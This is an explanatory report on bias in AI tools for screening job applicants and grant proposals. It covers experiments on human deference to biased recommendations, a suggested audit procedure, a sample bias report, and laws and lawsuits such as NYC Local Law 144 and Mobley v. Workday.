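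Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows how often the AI's recommendations favoured white candidates and the estimated share of participants' choices that did.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
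| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only slightly. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced too. For high-status jobs, they were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI severely favoured non-white ones.

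Some participants had first taken an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and this may have reduced the bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% in this group. The paper itself reports a change in the overall pattern of choices, with shifts of about 13% away from the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from the reminder about stereotypes.

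The experiment may overstate how far people would follow a tool's recommendations in practice. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to overrule the AI, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. The researchers also discarded 429 of the 1,955 otherwise usable rounds because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

### Professionals and real recruiters

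Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. Gaudeul and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, and paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed. One version of the AI favoured men and Germans, while the other ignored gender and nationality. Participants were equally likely to follow either version, even though the researchers had told those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

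Evidence from a real recruitment agency is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, a recommender system (not an LLM following a prompt) listed 100 candidates, and the recruiter could either use the list or skip it and search by hand. The researchers divided the rate at which women in the CV database were selected by the rate for men:

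- The system's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.70.
- Recruiters who skipped the list contacted candidates at a ratio of 0.81.
- Recruiters who used the list and then searched for more candidates reached 0.85.

Recruiters' choices from the list raised the ratio (0.79), but their later searches raised it more (0.88). They also had more freedom than the participants in Washington. On average, they viewed 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people, so they could look well beyond the system's suggestions.

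Recruiters chose which lists to use, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the job, so this was not a randomised experiment and the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The ratios also cover the whole database, so they partly reflect the different occupations of men and women. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so it is unclear how recruiters corrected the imbalance.

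Overruling a tool more often does not always improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. An employer should therefore check the reviewers' decisions as well as the tool's, including whether reviewers defer to the tool more often for some groups than for others.

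### Judging before seeing the score

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's assessment can make them more independent. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mock criminal cases. Participants read witness statements and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before judging.

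People who make their own judgement first can still be swayed by the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's and then made a final one. They gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, whether or not it was better, and time pressure increased its influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research that found that having people commit to a judgement first reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

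Warnings can help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of tissue with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Participants were less likely to follow the mistakes if they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it and used the AI still made more errors than people working alone.

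Vicente and Matute found that people who had help from a biased AI went on making its mistakes when they later worked without it. A recruiter who has used a biased tool for months may therefore no longer be an independent check on it, even if the employer hides its scores.

Accuracy figures can hide this influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report an experiment with 290 people that compared decision support that recommended an answer with support designed around testing hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations led them to require less evidence and make different kinds of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

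Few of these tests involved job applications, so the remedies' effect on hiring is uncertain. Having reviewers judge first is still worth trying, because it only requires the software to hide the score until they have recorded a decision.

### A sequence for one hiring round or grant call

Suppose an employer has 400 applications for 20 interview places. It could proceed as follows.

1. Before reading any applications, fix the criteria and run paired tests on old applications, using the exact prompt and model. If the gap is too large, change the prompt or the model, or do without the tool.

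2. Replace names and other irrelevant details with reference numbers. Store information about applicants' groups separately.

3. Score each application on its own with five wordings of the prompt, and average the results. This takes 2,000 calls if the model scores all the criteria together, and more if it scores them one at a time.

4. Score 50 applications again to find the margin for ties. Suppose it is 3 points and the 20th-highest score is 81. If 12 applicants score above 84 and 22 score between 78 and 84, the 12 get interviews and the 22 compete for the other eight places.

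5. Mix those 22 applications with 60 chosen at random from the 366 below the margin. Two reviewers read all 82 without scores or summaries, and record a decision and a reason for each. At ten minutes per application, this takes each of them about 14 hours.

6. Show the reviewers the tool's assessments, which may point out something they missed. Keep their first decisions on record and require a reason for any change.

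7. Look at what the reviewers decided about the 60. If they would have interviewed several, the tool is rejecting good applicants, and people should read the rest of the 366. If they would have interviewed none, there could still be about 16 good applicants among the 366, because 60 is a small sample.

8. Compare selection rates between groups twice, once after the tool's scoring and once after the human decisions, to see where any gap arises.

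The employer could skip the random sample to save time, but it would then learn nothing about the people its tool rejected.

A funder can follow much the same sequence, but people should decide which proposals to fund, and the model should only flag those that may be weakest. Two experts can check each flagged proposal, as at "la Caixa". The funder should also send them some proposals that the model didn't flag, so that they can't infer from a request for a quick review that the model rated a proposal as weak. If several proposals are still tied at the end, a lottery is fairer than choosing between them by small differences in the model's scores.

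## Reporting bias openly and what the law requires

An employer that works through these steps has test results, selection rates and a record of its reviewers' decisions. Applicants and other outsiders see none of this unless the employer publishes it, and few laws require it to.

### What a useful report contains

"We tested our AI for bias" tells readers very little, because an employer could write it after trying two names on ten CVs with last year's model. A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

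- what the tool produces, where the cut-off is and who reads the applications below it
- the exact model version, the prompt and the dates of the tests
- which groups the tester compared, and which cues stood for them
- the number of cases, including unusable answers and people whose group is unknown
- each gap with its margin of error, separately for each job or funding call
- the remedies the employer tried, including those that failed
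- what nobody has tested
- how to challenge a decision.

An employer may not want to publish its full prompt, since applicants could copy the wording into their CVs. It could publish the criteria and show the prompt only to an auditor.

A short report might look like this (all the figures are invented):

> Our tool scores applications for two jobs from 0 to 100. Recruiters read every application that scores above 60, and one in 20 of the rest. Software removes names and addresses before scoring. In September 2026 we tested ExampleLM 4 (version of 3 August 2026) with prompt 7. We checked whether non-native phrasing in the written answers affects who passes. We also had the tool rescore this year's applications and compared the pass rates of men and women. We left out 41 applicants who did not state their sex.

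| Job | Comparison | Cases | Gap in pass rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service adviser | Standard minus non-native phrasing | 1,000 pairs | 2.8 (1.1 to 4.5) |
| Warehouse supervisor | Standard minus non-native phrasing | 1,000 pairs | 0.3 (−1.4 to 2.0) |
| Customer service adviser | Men minus women | 200 men, 300 women | 3.0 (−5.5 to 11.5) |
| Warehouse supervisor | Men minus women | 300 men, 60 women | 10.0 (−1.4 to 21.4) |

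> The model gave no usable score in 6 of the 4,000 paired runs. The first gap was 5.1 points with our previous prompt. Scoring each criterion separately reduced it, but telling the model to ignore grammar made no clear difference. We have not tested for bias by age or disability. If we reject your application, you can ask within 30 days for a person to reconsider it without seeing the score.

This employer has reduced but not removed a bias against non-native phrasing in one job. In the last row, the tool passed 30% of the men and 20% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67, but with only 60 women the gap could be due to chance. An employer that published only statistically significant results would omit this row. This employer should publish it and then run a paired test for sex in that job.

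### Versions for the public, applicants and recruiters

The public version should be the full report, because researchers and journalists need the counts to check the percentages.

An applicant mostly wants to know about her own case. Before she applies, she needs to know that a tool will score her application and which criteria it will use. If the employer rejects her, it should tell her which criterion led to the rejection and what evidence the tool found. She can correct a finding such as "We found nothing about handling complaints." The employer should take this information from the scores and quotations it recorded at the time, not from an explanation the model generates afterwards.

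Recruiters need a short note next to the score explaining what to do about the bias. For the customer service job, it might tell them to treat scores between 57 and 63 as ties and to read those applicants' answers before looking at the scores. A warning alone may not be enough, as Gaudeul and colleagues found with HR and banking professionals.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website that gives the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic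 group and each combination of the two. The summary must also describe the data and give the number of people whose group is unknown.

The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects people, and scoring rates if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 12 of 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, compared with three of 12 Asian women (25%), a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could post this result and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

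A tool can pass the four-fifths rule at the median score but fail it at the employer's own cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the tool takes 2 points off everyone in a small group. About 42% of the group would score above the median, a ratio of 0.84, which passes the rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of other applicants, 3.3% of the group would reach that score, and the ratio would be 0.65.

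The requirement to publish counts is valuable because it lets readers find errors, such as one in the city's other worked example. The table by race shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, a ratio of 0.97. The table that splits each race by sex shows 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women selected, which adds up to 172 of 395, a ratio of 0.84. The second table's figures match the overall totals for men and women, so the error is probably in the first table.

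The audits don't cover age or disability, although both have been consistent sources of bias in tests of LLMs. Employers don't have to break results down by job, so an audit can miss the kind of gap that the pymetrics study found in individual positions. The audit is also due once a year regardless of how often the supplier changes the model, which may be several times in that period.

Many tools are exempt from the law. New York City applies it only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore exempt. A tool that only writes summaries is probably exempt too, because the law covers "simplified output" such as scores, tags and rankings.

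Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool, and the notice must explain how to request an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but under the city's rules employers need not provide an alternative.

### How the city enforced it

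For *Null Compliance*, students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had no tool, or had decided that theirs was exempt. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit (2024-N-6) of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

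The department had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. All 32 companies had posted something, so we can't use this comparison to draw conclusions about employers that posted no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, given how few of the test complaints reached it. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems.

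The fines are large enough to matter if the city imposes them. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and was enforcing its laws more aggressively. It is not yet clear whether that will extend to hiring tools.

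### California, Colorado and the European Union

California relies mainly on its existing discrimination law. Under regulations that its Civil Rights Council brought into force in October 2025, employers must keep the data from automated hiring systems for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations therefore give employers a reason to test, but do not require them to test or publish anything. Separate privacy regulations apply to tools that replace or largely replace human judgement in decisions such as hiring. From January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must tell people about such tools in advance and explain on request how they used them.

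In 2024 Colorado passed a stricter law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops annual impact assessments but still requires companies to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

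The new Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Rejected applicants will be able to correct inaccurate information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the law's many exemptions and points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

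The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide who gets into a school or university, or assess what students have learned. Suppliers of these systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers and schools will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems, keep records and tell the people affected that a system is being used. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-scoring tool may take on the supplier's duties as well.

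None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new start date for recruitment and education tools is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Even then, unlike in New York, employers will not have to publish selection rates.

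### The federal retreat and *Mobley v. Workday*

US federal agencies have moved in the other direction. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Disparate impact is the theory that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, and it is the legal theory that best fits a biased evaluator. Applicants can still sue, because the order can't repeal an act of Congress, but they have to do so without the government's help.

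The most important of these private cases is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells HR software to more than 11,500 organisations, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He said that companies using the tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Three other applicants later joined as named plaintiffs, and the case now includes claims of sex discrimination. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday denies the allegations and says its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify protected attributes.

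In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. Her main rulings in 2026 were:

- On 6 March, she held that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants, and not only employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. She dismissed the California claims and one disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again.
- On 1 June, she ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney–client privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
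- On 22 June, she allowed the revised California claims, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools could infer illness from signs such as medical leave.
- On 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the end of the case.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the June order also rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law depends on whether its customers are liable. A supplier that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can be directly liable for its own part in the process.

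No court has found that Workday's tools are biased. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. Bussing sums up the March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and refuse permission for wider class actions. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

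That last comparison can't show much about bias. People who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected, whichever employers they applied to. To find out whether the features made a difference, someone would have to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, the data handed over in the case doesn't include applicants' ages.

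The ruling on privilege may matter most for open reporting. It suggests a company can test its tool under its lawyers' direction and keep the results out of court. DLA Piper suggests employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Such protection may encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise ignore, but the people affected may never see the results.

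### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

In 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose platform assesses job applicants for large companies, on grounds that don't depend on bias. They allege that the company compiled personal data about them without the required disclosures or their consent, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and dispute the reports that credit and background-checking agencies hold on them.

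The plaintiffs would have to show that Eightfold produced such reports without following the rules, but not that its scores were unfair. According to the National Law Review, damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a database of a billion profiles. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its data comes from candidates and customers. In July 2026 it was asking the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is a software company and not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

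If the plaintiffs win, applicants may gain the right to see and correct the information such a tool holds about them. That would help an applicant whose profile lists the wrong degree, but it would do little for one with an accurate profile whose score is too low because of her age. She would need to see other people's scores to notice the problem.

### Voluntary reporting by research funders

These laws barely address research grants. New York's covers hiring and promotion, and neither research funding nor peer review appears on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Funders therefore mostly set their own rules.

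Existing rules tend to address confidentiality rather than bias. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned peer reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques, and a group of large UK funders told reviewers not to use it for their assessments. These bans protect confidential proposals that reviewers might otherwise paste into a chatbot. They don't cover a tool that the funder itself runs, even though such a tool could affect every applicant.

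Two documents give funders some guidance on this, though neither is binding. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which many funders have signed, has asked them since 2012 to be explicit about the criteria they use to evaluate applicants. *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), draws on funders' experience with AI to help other funders decide whether and how to use it.

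A funder's report should contain much the same information as an employer's, but with results for each call and for groups such as proposals from early-career researchers, from less prestigious universities or on unusual topics. For a triage tool like the one at "la Caixa", it should give the number of proposals the model flagged, how many of those the human experts reinstated, and how many good proposals were found in a random sample of the rejected ones.

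Small numbers are a bigger problem for funders than for large employers. If 40 proposals in a call come from less prestigious universities and the model flags eight, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could be from about 10% to 35%. The funder could combine results from several calls, as long as it used the same model and prompt throughout and also published each call's figures.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

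The main argument for compulsory audits is that the people affected can't detect the bias themselves. A rejected applicant sees only their own decision. The employer has the data to find a pattern, but publishing an unfavourable result could invite a lawsuit, so under a voluntary system the companies that publish will tend to be those with the most favourable results. Compulsory publication also lets outsiders check the regulator's work. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems that the city had missed only because the companies had posted their audits.

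Critics of New York's law rightly object that its measure is too narrow. An audit based on impact ratios can't separate bias from real differences in quality, and pooling results across jobs can hide a gap between groups. These faults lie in the choice of test, and a law could address them by requiring separate results for each job at the employer's real cut-off, along with a paired test of the current model.

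False reassurance is harder to prevent. Applicants may take "independently audited" to mean that the tool passed, although New York's law has no pass mark. Setting one could make this worse, because companies would aim only for 0.8, perhaps by adjusting a tool until the pooled ratio reached it. It would probably be better to require companies to publish the gaps and what they haven't tested, and let courts and regulators decide what is acceptable.

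Cost is a reasonable concern for small employers. Running 1,000 pairs through an LLM takes only 2,000 short calls, so most of the expense is likely to come from preparing the cases and paying an independent auditor. New York lets employers share an audit based on several companies' data, which spreads the cost. But a shared audit may provide little information about an employer that uses its own prompt and company description. The supplier could pay for the full audit, and each employer could then run a smaller paired test with its own settings.

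Missing demographic data is the most serious practical obstacle to comparing selection rates. Many applicants don't provide it, as the pymetrics study showed. New York requires employers to publish the number of applicants whose demographics are unknown but sets no limit on it, so an audit could leave out most applicants. Guessing people's race from their names would add errors and might be illegal in some places. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which makes the data somewhat easier to collect in Europe. A paired test avoids the problem because the tester chooses the demographic cues and doesn't need real applicants' data.

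New York also largely leaves employers to decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and a better test would not fix that. A simple remedy would be to require every employer that uses an evaluator to say so publicly and explain any exemption it claims. Regulators would then have a list of employers to check, instead of having to wait for complaints from people who don't know that a tool rejected them.
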